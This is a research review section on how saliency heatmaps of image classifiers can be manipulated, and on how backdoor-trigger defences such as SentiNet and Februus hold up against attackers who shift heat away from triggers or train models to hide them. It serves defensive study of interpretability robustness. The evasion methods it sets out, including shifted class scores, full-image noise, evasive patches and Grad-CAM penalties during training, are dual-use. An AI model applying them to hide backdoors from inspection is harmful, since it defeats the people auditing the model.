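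A steep slope off the data can be detected by changing the input, since the model really is that sensitive. If someone raises the tax entry by 0.01 and leaves the income alone, the bank's score falls by 10. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a manipulation that can't be detected from the probabilities this way. If an attacker adds the same function $q(x)$ to all the scores, every score's gradient changes by the gradient of $q$, but the probabilities stay the same for every input because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

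Suppose a sign classifier has two classes, again with a trigger pixel $x_1$ and a background pixel $x_2$. The "speed limit" score is $5x_1$ and the "stop" score is 0, so the heatmap for "speed limit" correctly marks the trigger. We then add $q = 5x_2 - 5x_1$ to both scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed limit" score | $5x_1$ | $5x_2$ |
| "Stop" score | 0 | $5x_2 - 5x_1$ |
| Difference | $5x_1$ | $5x_1$ |
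| Gradient of "speed limit" score | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

The background pixel now has all the heat and no influence on any probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret list Grad-CAM among the methods that use these raw scores, and it can be attacked very simply. In a network that ends by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum, the attacker can subtract the target class's weights from every class's weights, including the target's own. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but sets the target class's weights to zero, so its Grad-CAM map is zero for every image, with or without a trigger. A blank map would look suspicious, so a careful attacker would instead choose a shift that leaves weight on feature maps that respond to harmless parts of the scene.

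This manipulation is exact and needs no experiment to confirm it, but it is easy to undo. A defender can remove any $q$ by subtracting the average of all the class scores before computing the gradient. The defender can also use the gradient of the training loss, which $q$ does not affect because the loss depends on the scores only through softmax. Neither measure helps against the method of Anders and colleagues, which can also change the slopes of the differences between scores. When a defender removes a region and measures the effect, $q$ can distort the change in the raw score, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend looking at the change in probabilities or accuracy as well as the raw score.

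If the slopes of the scores can vary this freely, it is puzzling that the heatmaps of honestly trained networks so often mark the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training, as a side effect, makes the scores follow the distribution of real images, which gives the gradients a recognisable structure. In their experiments, strengthening this match made heatmaps more informative and weakening it made them less so. If their explanation is right, an attacker who controls the training has no reason to preserve that match.

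## Experiments with small perturbations of the whole image

Two sets of experiments showed that the heatmaps of real networks move under image changes too small to see, a question the mathematics leaves open. Ghorbani and colleagues circulated their experiments in 2017 and published them in 2019. Dombrowski and colleagues made a stronger claim, also in 2019. Both groups used ordinary image classifiers without backdoors, and both let the attacker change every pixel.

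### Measuring how much a heatmap has changed

Researchers usually compare two heatmaps by how they rank pixels from hottest to coolest. Top-k overlap is the share of the k hottest pixels that the two maps have in common. Rank correlation compares the whole ranking. Here is an invented heatmap for a row of six pixels, before and after an attack. Pixels A and B are the trigger.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
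|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat before | **0.35** | **0.25** | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Heat after | 0.15 | 0.12 | **0.35** | **0.25** | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The two hottest pixels are A and B before the attack and C and D after it, so the top-2 overlap is 0%. The top-4 overlap is 100%, because these four pixels are the four hottest both times. The overlap can depend this much on k, so a figure reported without k means little.

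Spearman's rank correlation uses the number of places $d_i$ by which each of the $n$ pixels has moved in the order:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Here A and B fall two places and C and D rise two, which gives 0.54. Kendall's rank correlation is based on pairs of pixels. Of the 15 pairs, 11 keep their order and 4 reverse it, so the correlation is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead defines Kendall's measure as the share of pairs that keep their order, which would be 73% here.

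A defender who masks the two hottest pixels after this attack misses the trigger completely, even though the heatmaps before and after the attack are fairly similar by Spearman correlation (0.54). Rank correlation weights the cool background as heavily as the hot region, but the background doesn't affect the mask. Top-k overlap better measures what matters to a defender, provided that k is about the size of the mask.

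### Pushing the heat away from its original place

Ghorbani and colleagues studied an attacker who changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ brightness levels to make the heatmap as different as possible while keeping the predicted class. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network, classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they trained their own convolutional network, which reached 73% accuracy.

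The researchers attacked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity for a reference image, then passes the differences back from the class score to the pixels. They rescaled every map so that its heat added up to 1, so multiplying every pixel's heat by the same factor did not count as a change.

Their baseline was random noise, which moves each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. They compared it with two attacks. The top-k attack reduces the total heat of the k pixels that were hottest at the start. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average position of the pixels weighted by their heat. (In the six-pixel example the centre moves from position 2.48 to position 3.14.) Both attacks proceed in the same way:

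1. Compute how the attacker's measure responds to each pixel.
2. Move every pixel half a brightness level in the direction that helps.
3. Cut back any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat 300 times, then keep the image with the greatest change among those whose predicted class is still the original one.

With random noise alone, at $\epsilon = 8$, the heatmaps of the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 hottest pixels, for all three heatmap methods. For comparison, two unrelated maps would share only about 2%, because 1,000 pixels are about 2% of an ImageNet picture. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the noise mostly changed which individual pixels were hottest and did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

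The two deliberate attacks lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, and the maps changed significantly even at $\epsilon = 2$. The predicted class stayed the same throughout. The network's confidence barely changed, and in some of the printed examples it rose. Integrated gradients was the most robust method, though the attacks still worked on it. The maps changed less for CIFAR-10 images than for the larger ImageNet images, as one would expect if small changes add up over the number of pixels.

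The top-k and mass-centre attacks move heat away from its original location but don't control where it goes. In the published version, the researchers added an attack that moves heat to a chosen area. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, again with $\epsilon = 8$ and for every method they tried. Of their experiments, this is the closest to what a backdoor attacker would want, because the attacker would need to put heat on a harmless region picked in advance. It is also the least well measured. Each image needs its own target area, so they showed examples and gave no average.

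Ghorbani and colleagues plotted their averages for the other attacks as curves, but later work gives exact numbers for the same kind of measurement. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reports that an ordinarily trained classifier of German traffic signs had an accuracy of 98.57%, but its heatmaps kept a top-k overlap of only 54% under attack, with a Kendall correlation of 0.68. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the overlap was 39% and the correlation was 0.46. So on traffic signs, roughly half of the hottest pixels stayed among the hottest. That is a large change, but it might still leave a defender with a usable mask.

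### Steering a heatmap to a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues let the attacker choose the entire heatmap. They picked two photographs at random, computed the heatmap of one, and changed the other until its heatmap looked like that one. In their main illustration, a picture of a dog has the heatmap of a picture of a cat. In another, the heatmap shows a sentence saying that it has been manipulated.

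Write $h(x)$ for the heatmap of image $x$, $h^t$ for the target heatmap and $p(x)$ for the list of all class probabilities. The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes this sum small:

$$\lVert h(x+\delta) - h^t\rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\lVert p(x+\delta) - p(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target. The second keeps the probabilities of all classes at their original values, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. This is stricter than requiring only that the label stay the same. A defender who logged the model's confidence, or its second- and third-ranked classes, would see no change.

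The researchers ran the attack on a pretrained VGG-16 network, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six heatmap methods. The plain gradient, the gradient times the pixel value, and integrated gradients all use gradients with respect to the pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution replace the gradient with other rules for passing importance back. The searches took 500 to 1,500 steps and used softplus in place of ReLU.

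No image's predicted class changed. The median length of the change in the output was on the order of 0.001 for every method, so typically no class probability moved by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. Dombrowski and colleagues used box plots to report structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. By all three measures, the manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the manipulated photographs closely resembled the originals. The researchers obtained comparable results for plain gradients on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), and some successes on CIFAR-10.

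They measured the similarity of the images afterwards and inspected them by eye, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues fixed a limit on the change to each pixel. We therefore can't tell from the two experiments which attack does more damage for the same amount of visible change. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) later ran both attacks with a fixed limit, from 2 to 16 for the top-k attack and 8 for the steering attack. It included a larger network, ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients were again more fragile than smoothed versions on most measures.

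The steering result is more worrying for a defender than the scrambling result, because a steered map can look like an ordinary map of an ordinary object. A defender might learn to distrust scrambled maps, which look like noise.

### Shifts of a pixel or two

Top-k overlap can exaggerate the damage because it ignores how far the hot pixels have moved. In the six-pixel example, the overlap would also be 0% if the heat had moved to E and F, at the far end of the row. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that this has made heatmaps seem more fragile than they are. It reports that random noise can look as strong as a deliberate attack under the usual measures.

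Their alternative counts an originally hot pixel as preserved if a pixel within $w$ pixels of it is hot after the attack. In the example with $w = 1$, pixel B counts as preserved because C is next to it, but A does not, so the score is 50%. With $w = 2$, the score is 100%. If E and F had become hot instead, the score would be 0% for both values of $w$.

When Kamath and colleagues repeated the top-k attack on integrated gradients, the result depended heavily on the measure. On handwritten digits and on clothes, the overlap was near 40%, but the score with $w = 1$ was above 90%. On digits, clothes and German traffic signs, fewer than 20% of the samples changed by more than the one-pixel window allows. In one photograph of a flower, the overlap was 14%, but 37% of the original hot pixels had a hot pixel in the new heatmap within one pixel, and 62% had one within two.

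The new measure can overstate stability. The digit images have 784 pixels, and the experiment used the 100 hottest. A window of one pixel on each side covers nine pixels, so the windows around 100 well-scattered hot pixels could cover the entire image, and two unrelated maps would then get a perfect score. Hot pixels in real maps cluster, which reduces the problem, but a score of 90% is still weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

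A defender masks a connected region rather than single pixels. If the heatmap comes from a 7-by-7 grid stretched over a 224-by-224 image, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift doesn't matter. Many of the heatmap changes behind the low overlap figures in this literature would not harm a defender.

Kamath and colleagues also observe that heat which moves during an attack often stays within the object. In three flower photographs with overlaps between 4% and 45%, they found that the changes lay inside the flower. This is reassuring for someone checking whether a classifier looks at flowers, but not for someone looking for a sticker on a stop sign. If the heat moves from the sticker to the letters, it is still on the sign, but the mask misses the trigger.

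### How recent papers restate the finding

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat the result as settled. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) start from it and look for proofs that parts of a heatmap cannot change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heatmap methods, condenses both original papers into one formal statement. For typical inputs to a ReLU network, a perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, but changes the heatmap by at least $C$, "where C can be made arbitrarily large".

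This statement overstates the evidence in two respects. First, it lists Grad-CAM as vulnerable, but neither original paper tested Grad-CAM. The best sign that whole-image noise can move a Grad-CAM map comes from the SentiNet developers' own trial. Second, $C$ cannot be arbitrarily large for plain gradients on any given ReLU network, because the network's weights limit the length of its gradient, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that limit.

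In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space. Their heatmaps score each tile of the image by the similarity between its embedding and that of a text such as "bench", without using gradients. The attack, X-Shift, searches for pixel changes that make the chosen tiles resemble another text, such as "ground", while a separate term in its objective keeps the overall answer at "bench".

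The answers hardly changed, and the largest reported change in any probability was 0.004. To compare the heatmaps, Babadi and Karimipour divided the number of tiles that were hot in both maps by the number that were hot in either. On ImageNet this ratio fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP. If both maps have the same number of hot tiles, that corresponds to a top-k overlap of 62% to 71%. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the ratio was between 0.73 and 0.87, or an overlap of 84% to 93%. They describe the shifts as substantial, and some of the shifts in their pictures are, but on average most of the hot tiles stayed hot. The experiment confirms that the problem extends beyond gradient heatmaps and older networks, but it doesn't show that an attacker can reliably clear the original region of hot tiles.

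### Which component is at fault

If a perturbation changes how a network processes an image, an accurate heatmap ought to change too, and it would be odd to blame the heatmap method for this. Ghorbani and colleagues had already conceded that the maps correctly describe the network on both the original and the perturbed image. But the measures they popularised count any change in the map as a failure when the predicted class stays the same, even if the network processes the two images differently.

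Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed dividing the change in the heatmap by the change the perturbation causes in the model. One version, relative output stability, divides by the change in the raw class scores. Suppose two perturbations each change the heatmap by 50%, but the first moves the scores by 0.1 and the second by 2. The ratios are 5 and 0.25, and only the first suggests an unstable method. Another version divides by the change in the network's internal representation, because a network can compute the same answer in a different way. Agarwal and colleagues tested these ratios with random noise on tabular data about loans, bail and income, not on images or against an attacker.

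In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into an objection to the usual tests. They argue that these tests borrow their perturbations from research on adversarial examples, and so measure how easily the network is disturbed. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, even though they were close to the original. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. The network can therefore respond differently to two images whose pixels are close.

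Their remedy is a new definition of similar inputs. An image $x'$ counts as similar to $x$ only if it passes two tests, where $S_c$ is the score of the predicted class and $a$ and $b$ are limits that the tester chooses:

$$|S_c(x') - S_c(x)| \le a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le b$$

Output similarity-based robustness, or OSR, is then the average distance between the heatmap of $x$ and the heatmaps of images similar to it, so a low value is good. To produce the similar images, Kiourti and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for each test image. This consists of one network that produces images and another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images were about 1,500 copies of the test image, and an added term in the training steered the score. Training took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

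They then trained a good network and a deliberately bad one on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. They reasoned that a measure that really assesses heatmap methods should rank the methods in the same order on both networks. An older measure, sensitivity, failed this test. It ranked integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one, and on the X-rays guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. OSR gave the same order on both networks every time.

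This is a real advantage, but it may come from the scale of the heatmaps, because OSR as defined does not rescale them. Multiplying every value in a map by 0.1 would improve its OSR tenfold without changing where the heat is, so a method that produces small numbers could rank well on every network. The limit on the score was also loose, since the generated images that Kiourti and colleagues display could differ from the original by up to 5 in the raw score. If the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 takes a class from a probability of 99.9% to about 87%. The experiments therefore hardly enforce the close outputs that the objection depends on.

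Their comparison of robustness with fidelity is more useful to a defender. Fidelity measures how well the heat of a set of pixels predicts the change in the score when the tester replaces those pixels with a neutral value. Integrated gradients did poorly on robustness but well on fidelity. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

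### Whether the objection helps a defender

The objection weakens the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues more than those of Dombrowski and colleagues. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the label stay the same, although they also observed little change in confidence. Dombrowski and colleagues designed their attack to keep the outputs close. Their perturbations were typically hardly visible and left the probabilities almost unchanged, so the original and perturbed images are similar inputs in the spirit of the new definition, yet the heatmaps still moved to wherever the researchers wanted.

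Kiourti and colleagues did not run an attack of this kind, and one would probably not show up in OSR, because OSR is an average. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 similar images move the heatmap by 0.01 and one moves it by 1. The average is only 0.011. That one image matters little in a general comparison of heatmap methods, but an attacker will look for it, so a defender has to consider the worst case.

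The objection doesn't help a defender. If a defence cuts out a harmless corner of the picture and leaves the trigger in place, the backdoor still fires, whether the heatmap was wrong or was a correct map of an erratic network.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the weakness lies in the network or in the heatmap method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) argues that the quality of a heatmap depends on the trained model as well as on the method, which suggests that one could train networks whose maps are harder to change with small perturbations. But a training-time attacker has already controlled the network's training, and the defender may be unable to retrain it.

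Stability is also not enough, because a method that returned the same picture for every input would have a perfect OSR but would never find a trigger. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that stabilise heatmaps do not guarantee that the model uses the right features. Researchers have also not agreed on how to measure stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews the ratios of Agarwal and colleagues and proposes another approach, based on the distribution of heatmap values. A defender could avoid much of this debate by measuring how much of a known trigger the mask covers before and after an attack. The experiments in this section could not do that because their images contained no triggers.

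### From ordinary images to backdoored models

The original attacks need white-box access, meaning that the attacker can compute gradients through the network and the heatmap method. This is a severe restriction for most uses of heatmaps but a mild one for backdoors, because an attacker who trained the model has its weights and only needs to know or guess which heatmap the defender will compute. The restriction remains severe for an attacker who only added doctored images to someone else's dataset.

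Two recent papers suggest ways around it. Babadi and Karimipour call X-Shift a grey-box attack, but it follows the gradient with respect to the pixels and so needs much the same access. But they also tested perturbations made for one version of CLIP on another. The ratio of shared to total hot tiles was 0.63 in one such transfer, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 when they attacked the version the perturbation was made for. An attacker with a similar model could therefore achieve part of the effect.

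*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack that uses only the model's predictions and heatmaps, without computing gradients itself. The attack finds the class that the model ranks second for an image, then takes a photograph that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. It selects the pixel values where that photograph's heatmap is hottest and blends between 3% and 15% of those values into the original image. On ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this single step changed gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT more than random noise did.

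Only changes at the lower end of this range are invisible. A 3% blend can change a pixel by at most about 8 brightness levels, but a 15% blend can change it by up to 38. Pesce and colleagues measured the total change in the heatmap's values, not where the high values moved, so their result does not demonstrate misdirection. The attacker must also see the heatmaps, which a defender has no reason to publish.

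All of these experiments also used digital files, so the network received exactly the pixel values the attacker had set. Nobody printed a perturbed picture, photographed it and checked the heatmap again. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks that use a physical object, such as a sticker.

The most important limitation is that the experiments did not include a trigger. The researchers compared each heatmap with an earlier heatmap of the same photograph, not with a known cause of the prediction. A network might recognise a truck by its wheels, cab or trailer, so heat can move from one to another and still mark something relevant. But when a sticker activates a backdoor, that one small region determines the answer, and a heatmap that leaves it is wrong. Making other regions hotter than the sticker might be hard if the score is very sensitive to the sticker, or easy if the score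 has saturated.

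## Tests of trigger-finding defences against informed attackers

The developers tested SentiNet and Februus on images to which they had added a trigger or an adversarial patch, so they knew what caused each prediction, unlike with the photographs in the earlier experiments. They measured how well their defences worked, then tried to defeat them as an attacker would. Both defences withstood most of these attempts. But the attempts were too few and too narrow to justify the developers' confidence, and other researchers have reported attacks that succeeded.

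### How SentiNet judges an image

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to catch malicious objects that occupy one small region and work on many different images. Most planted triggers fit this description, as do general-purpose adversarial patches. SentiNet exploits the fact that these objects are reusable, since a sticker that controls the model's prediction on almost any image should also control it on the defender's clean images.

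SentiNet works in six steps:

1. *Class proposal.* A conventional segmentation program called selective search splits the image into candidate pieces by their patterns and edges. SentiNet runs the classifier on each piece and keeps the most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole image. For ImageNet it keeps two.
2. *Masks.* It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and for each proposed class, and applies the 15% threshold to each map.
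3. *Subtraction.* It removes from the predicted class's mask any area that a proposed class's mask also covers. It keeps the original mask as a further candidate.
4. *Pasting.* It pastes each candidate region onto clean images, 100 of them in the experiments, and counts how many the classifier now assigns to the suspect image's class.
5. *Inert pattern.* It fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the clean images, and records the classifier's average confidence.
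6. *Comparison.* It checks whether this pair of numbers is unusual for a clean image.

Subtracting the masks for other classes helps when the heatmap marks more than the trigger. In one face-recognition example, the mask for the predicted class covered both the trigger in the corner and the person's face. The face also supported other classes, so subtraction left little besides the trigger.

SentiNet uses the inert pattern to identify regions that change predictions merely by covering things up. Suppose a stop sign has a sticker on it and the model answers "speed limit". SentiNet pastes the sticker onto 100 clean images, and the model labels 95 of them "speed limit". With noise in the sticker's place, the model's average confidence is still 90%, so the sticker's content must have changed the predictions. Now suppose the stop sign is clean and the mask covers most of it. Pasting that large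 region might make the model label 80 images "stop sign", but noise of the same size would leave the model with perhaps 30% confidence, because it hides most of the picture underneath.

The defender needs no examples of attacks to separate these cases. SentiNet plots the two numbers for clean images and fits a curve along the upper edge of the points. It uses the clean images that fall beyond this curve to estimate a threshold distance, then flags any input that lies further out.

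If an attacker makes the heatmap highlight a harmless region instead of the trigger, SentiNet pastes that region onto clean images. Few of them change class, so SentiNet accepts the doctored image.

### Detection without an informed attacker

Chou and colleagues first tested SentiNet on other researchers' published attacks, none of which was designed to evade a heatmap. The table gives the share of successful attacks that SentiNet caught and the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged. The inert pattern was random noise in every test except the video test.

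| Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted in a face-recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trigger planted in a road-sign detector | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch on an untampered ImageNet network | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches at once | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch, filmed on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The developers report an average true positive rate of 96.22% (attacks caught) and an average true negative rate of 95.36% (clean images passed). These are unweighted means over five runs. They leave out the printed patch and count the face-recognition attack twice, once with random noise and once with a checkered inert pattern. If the face trigger, the road-sign trigger and the single adversarial patch are each counted once, both rates are about 94%.

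The road-sign detector, from Gu and colleagues, was the only model in the table that had learned its backdoor from doctored training images. It misread 134 of 145 stop signs as warning signs when they had a yellow flower below the word "stop". SentiNet caught 114 of these and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs. This false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a road, because if one sign in a thousand had a trigger on it, SentiNet would raise about 150 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

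Chou and colleagues think coarse heatmaps probably caused the poor result. Grad-CAM took the detector's features from a 12-by-12 grid, compared with 16 by 16 for the face-recognition network, so each cell covered about 1.8 times as large a share of the image. A mask made of larger cells includes more of the sign around the flower. When SentiNet pastes this region onto a clean image, the piece of stop sign competes with the flower and also hides more of the picture. Both of SentiNet's measurements then separate clean signs from doctored ones less clearly, and the two groups overlapped in the plot. Chou and colleagues did not repeat the test with a finer heatmap, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

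The video test used footage of a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The undefended network recognised the banana in all 610 clean frames and was fooled in all 541 frames with the patch. SentiNet made mistakes on individual frames, but a majority vote over ten frames was correct throughout both videos. This is good evidence that the method works across changes of angle and position, but the test provides little evidence about informed attackers because the printed patch was an ordinary one.

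### Repainting instead of judging

Februus repaints the hottest Grad-CAM region of every image before classification, without deciding whether the image contains a trigger. Doan and colleagues designed it for systems such as self-driving cars, which need an answer even when an image may be doctored.

Februus repaints the region because covering it with a plain box can reduce the classifier's performance by as much as 10%. It does this with a generative adversarial network trained on clean, unlabelled images with random areas removed. Two networks check the repainting, one using the whole picture and the other using the filled area.

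| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Februus nearly eliminated these attacks but lowered accuracy on clean traffic signs by about 1.5 percentage points. It takes at most 30 milliseconds per image. SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds according to its developers, mostly for selective search, and 23.3 seconds according to Doan and colleagues.

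A wrong mask affects the two systems differently. If the mask covers part of a clean sign, Februus usually repairs the damage when it repaints the area, whereas SentiNet may raise a false alarm. But Februus, unlike SentiNet, doesn't test the region it has found, so if it repaints the wrong area, the trigger reaches the classifier without a warning.

Doan and colleagues also tried triggers designed to make Februus's repainting harder. None was meant to misdirect the heatmap. A trigger in several pieces succeeded only 0.32% of the time after Februus. A trigger covering a quarter of a German traffic sign succeeded 1.93% of the time, but the repainted signs were harder to recognise and accuracy fell to 80.61%. The most successful variant was a backdoor that worked only on the faces of 50 chosen people out of 170. Februus reduced its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and reducing it further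 would have meant accepting more errors.

Abbasi and colleagues consider such defences highly effective against visible, reusable patches. They warn that repainting can damage legitimate but unusual images, and that triggers made separately for each image often get past these defences.

### Noise over the whole image

Chou and colleagues computed full-image noise that reproduced the Grad-CAM map of a dog photograph with a "toaster" patch on it. Doan and colleagues moved the heat to a region they had chosen in advance, also with full-image noise. Both teams showed examples but did not report a success rate.

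Doan and colleagues, like the SentiNet team, excluded this attack because they were defending against physical objects in a scene. That is reasonable for a camera on a car, but less so for a service that accepts uploaded files, where the attacker can set every pixel.

Doan and colleagues also added the noise to images that contained a trigger. Noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM also made the network ignore the trigger, so the backdoor no longer worked. This is only weak evidence that the attack defeats itself, because the researchers had computed the noise to move the heat without also requiring it to preserve the prediction. Noise computed with that requirement might succeed, since Dombrowski and colleagues altered other kinds of heatmap while holding the outputs steady, though not on images with triggers.

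### Noise confined to a patch

Chou and colleagues also tried noise confined to one region, the only kind a patch attacker can use. When the noise covered the area where they wanted the heat, they got the intended map. When they put the noise in the top left corner and aimed for heat in the bottom right, the heat stayed near the noise. They concluded that localised noise can affect only the corresponding part of a Grad-CAM map, and that misdirection seems infeasible for an attacker limited to a patch.

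Their evidence for this general conclusion is a pair of example images. Doan and colleagues relied on the same result instead of testing Februus. In one passage they say the result shows that the attack is infeasible, and in another they call the attack an open challenge, which fits the evidence better.

Chou and colleagues did not analyse why the heat stayed close to the noise, but a likely explanation is that each cell of a late feature map responds mainly to pixels near its own position. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In VGG-16, the receptive field of a cell in the first layer is 3 by 3 pixels. It grows in later layers because each convolutional layer combines 3-by-3 neighbourhoods of the layer below, and pooling layers shrink the grid in between. At the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224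 pixels. That layer has 14 by 14 cells, whose centres are 16 pixels apart.

A 32-by-32-pixel sticker in the top left corner lies within the receptive fields of only 64 of these 196 cells. Whatever its design, the sticker cannot change the feature values in the other 132 cells, which include those near the bottom right corner.

Pixels within a receptive field have unequal influence. After three stacked layers with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, a cell depends on a 7-by-7 block of pixels. The central pixel can affect the cell by 49 routes through the layers, but a corner pixel has only one. If the weights along these routes are of similar size, pixels near the centre affect the cell far more than those at the edge, so a patch will mostly change the features close to it, as in the developers' example.

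But this is only a tendency. A larger patch reaches more cells, and one that covers a quarter of the image, about the size used in SentiNet's detection tests, can influence 169 of the 196 cells from the same corner. A distant pixel with few routes to a cell can also affect it strongly if the trained network has large weights on those routes.

Grad-CAM's weights also allow a change in one part of an image to affect the heat in a distant part. In VGG-16, the weights can depend on the entire image because several fully connected layers lie above the feature maps. Suppose a harmless object at the bottom right has a feature value of 2 in a map with weight 0.1, so its heat is 0.2. If a patch elsewhere raises the weight to 0.5, the object's heat rises to 1.0, although no feature near the object has changed. Experiments are needed to measure how much a patch can change the heatmap this way in a real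 network.

### Patches meant to fool the classifier and escape the heatmap

An attacker can evade the defence by keeping the heat on the patch too low for it to enter the mask, without moving the heat to a chosen place. Chou and colleagues first reduced the heat on a working patch, but the patch fooled the classifier less often as its heat fell.

The developers then made patches meant to achieve both goals, varying the weight given to each. For every setting, they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 ImageNet photographs, giving 4,000 images. They counted a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped with the Grad-CAM region. At the best setting, about 10% of the attempts both fooled the classifier and hid the patch. They took this as strong evidence that a patch cannot avoid Grad-CAM's highlighting without losing its ability to fool the classifier.

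The 10% figure is the most informative number in these tests because it measures both things the attacker needs. However, it is an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would use the best one. The average would be the same if four patches always worked and the other 36 never did. The developers describe the variation between patches as slight, which makes this unlikely, but they do not report the result for the best patch.

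The figure also measures how much of the patch the mask covers, not whether SentiNet detects the attack. A patch with 45% of its area in the mask counts as hidden, though that piece might still cause clean images to be misclassified and so reveal the attack, while a patch with 55% in the mask counts as found even if the piece is too incomplete to affect them. The real rate of evasion could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

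For the other steps, Chou and colleagues mostly argued that attacks would be difficult and did not measure them. They considered a patch that misleads the class proposal, so that subtraction removes part of the patch from the mask, and judged it very hard to build. They also considered a model trained to treat the inert pattern as a member of the target class. The defender can counter this simply by choosing the pattern after receiving the model. In the face-recognition test, changing from random noise to a checkered pattern raised false alarms only from one to two in 400.

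One attack did get past SentiNet without manipulating the heatmap. It used partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image, which fell on the clean side of the curve while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time. At that size, the noise used as the inert pattern sharply lowers the classifier's confidence, just as a large harmless region would. People on a street would probably notice a patch this large, but an automated system may have nobody watching.

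Chou and colleagues tested their own defence, so their failure to break it is weaker evidence than a failure by outsiders would be. They note that many earlier defences of neural networks did not hold up against attackers who knew about them. In the 2020 workshop version of their paper, the tests with an informed attacker used adversarial patches on a single untampered VGG-16 network. The backdoored models appear only in the detection tests, where no attacker was trying to evade the heatmap.

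This difference matters for a defender looking for triggers. An adversarial patch has to work with features that a clean network has already learned, so using those features strongly may conflict with keeping their heatmap values low. Training, by contrast, determines which features respond to a planted trigger. That could worsen the conflict, if the network has learned to depend on one conspicuous feature, or it could eliminate the conflict.

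*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) reported adversarial patches that usually changed the predictions of untampered networks, although Grad-CAM largely failed to highlight them. Even for these networks, then, the conflict between changing the prediction and staying hidden from the heatmap is less general than the SentiNet tests suggest.

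### Models trained to hide their triggers

Doan and colleagues tested an attacker who controls the training. They trained backdoored classifiers of Belgian traffic signs with an extra penalty on the Grad-CAM heat of images that contained the trigger. A weak penalty had little or no effect, and Februus still removed the trigger. A strong penalty lowered the classifier's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate. It also reduced the classifier's average confidence to below 20%, which a defender would notice.

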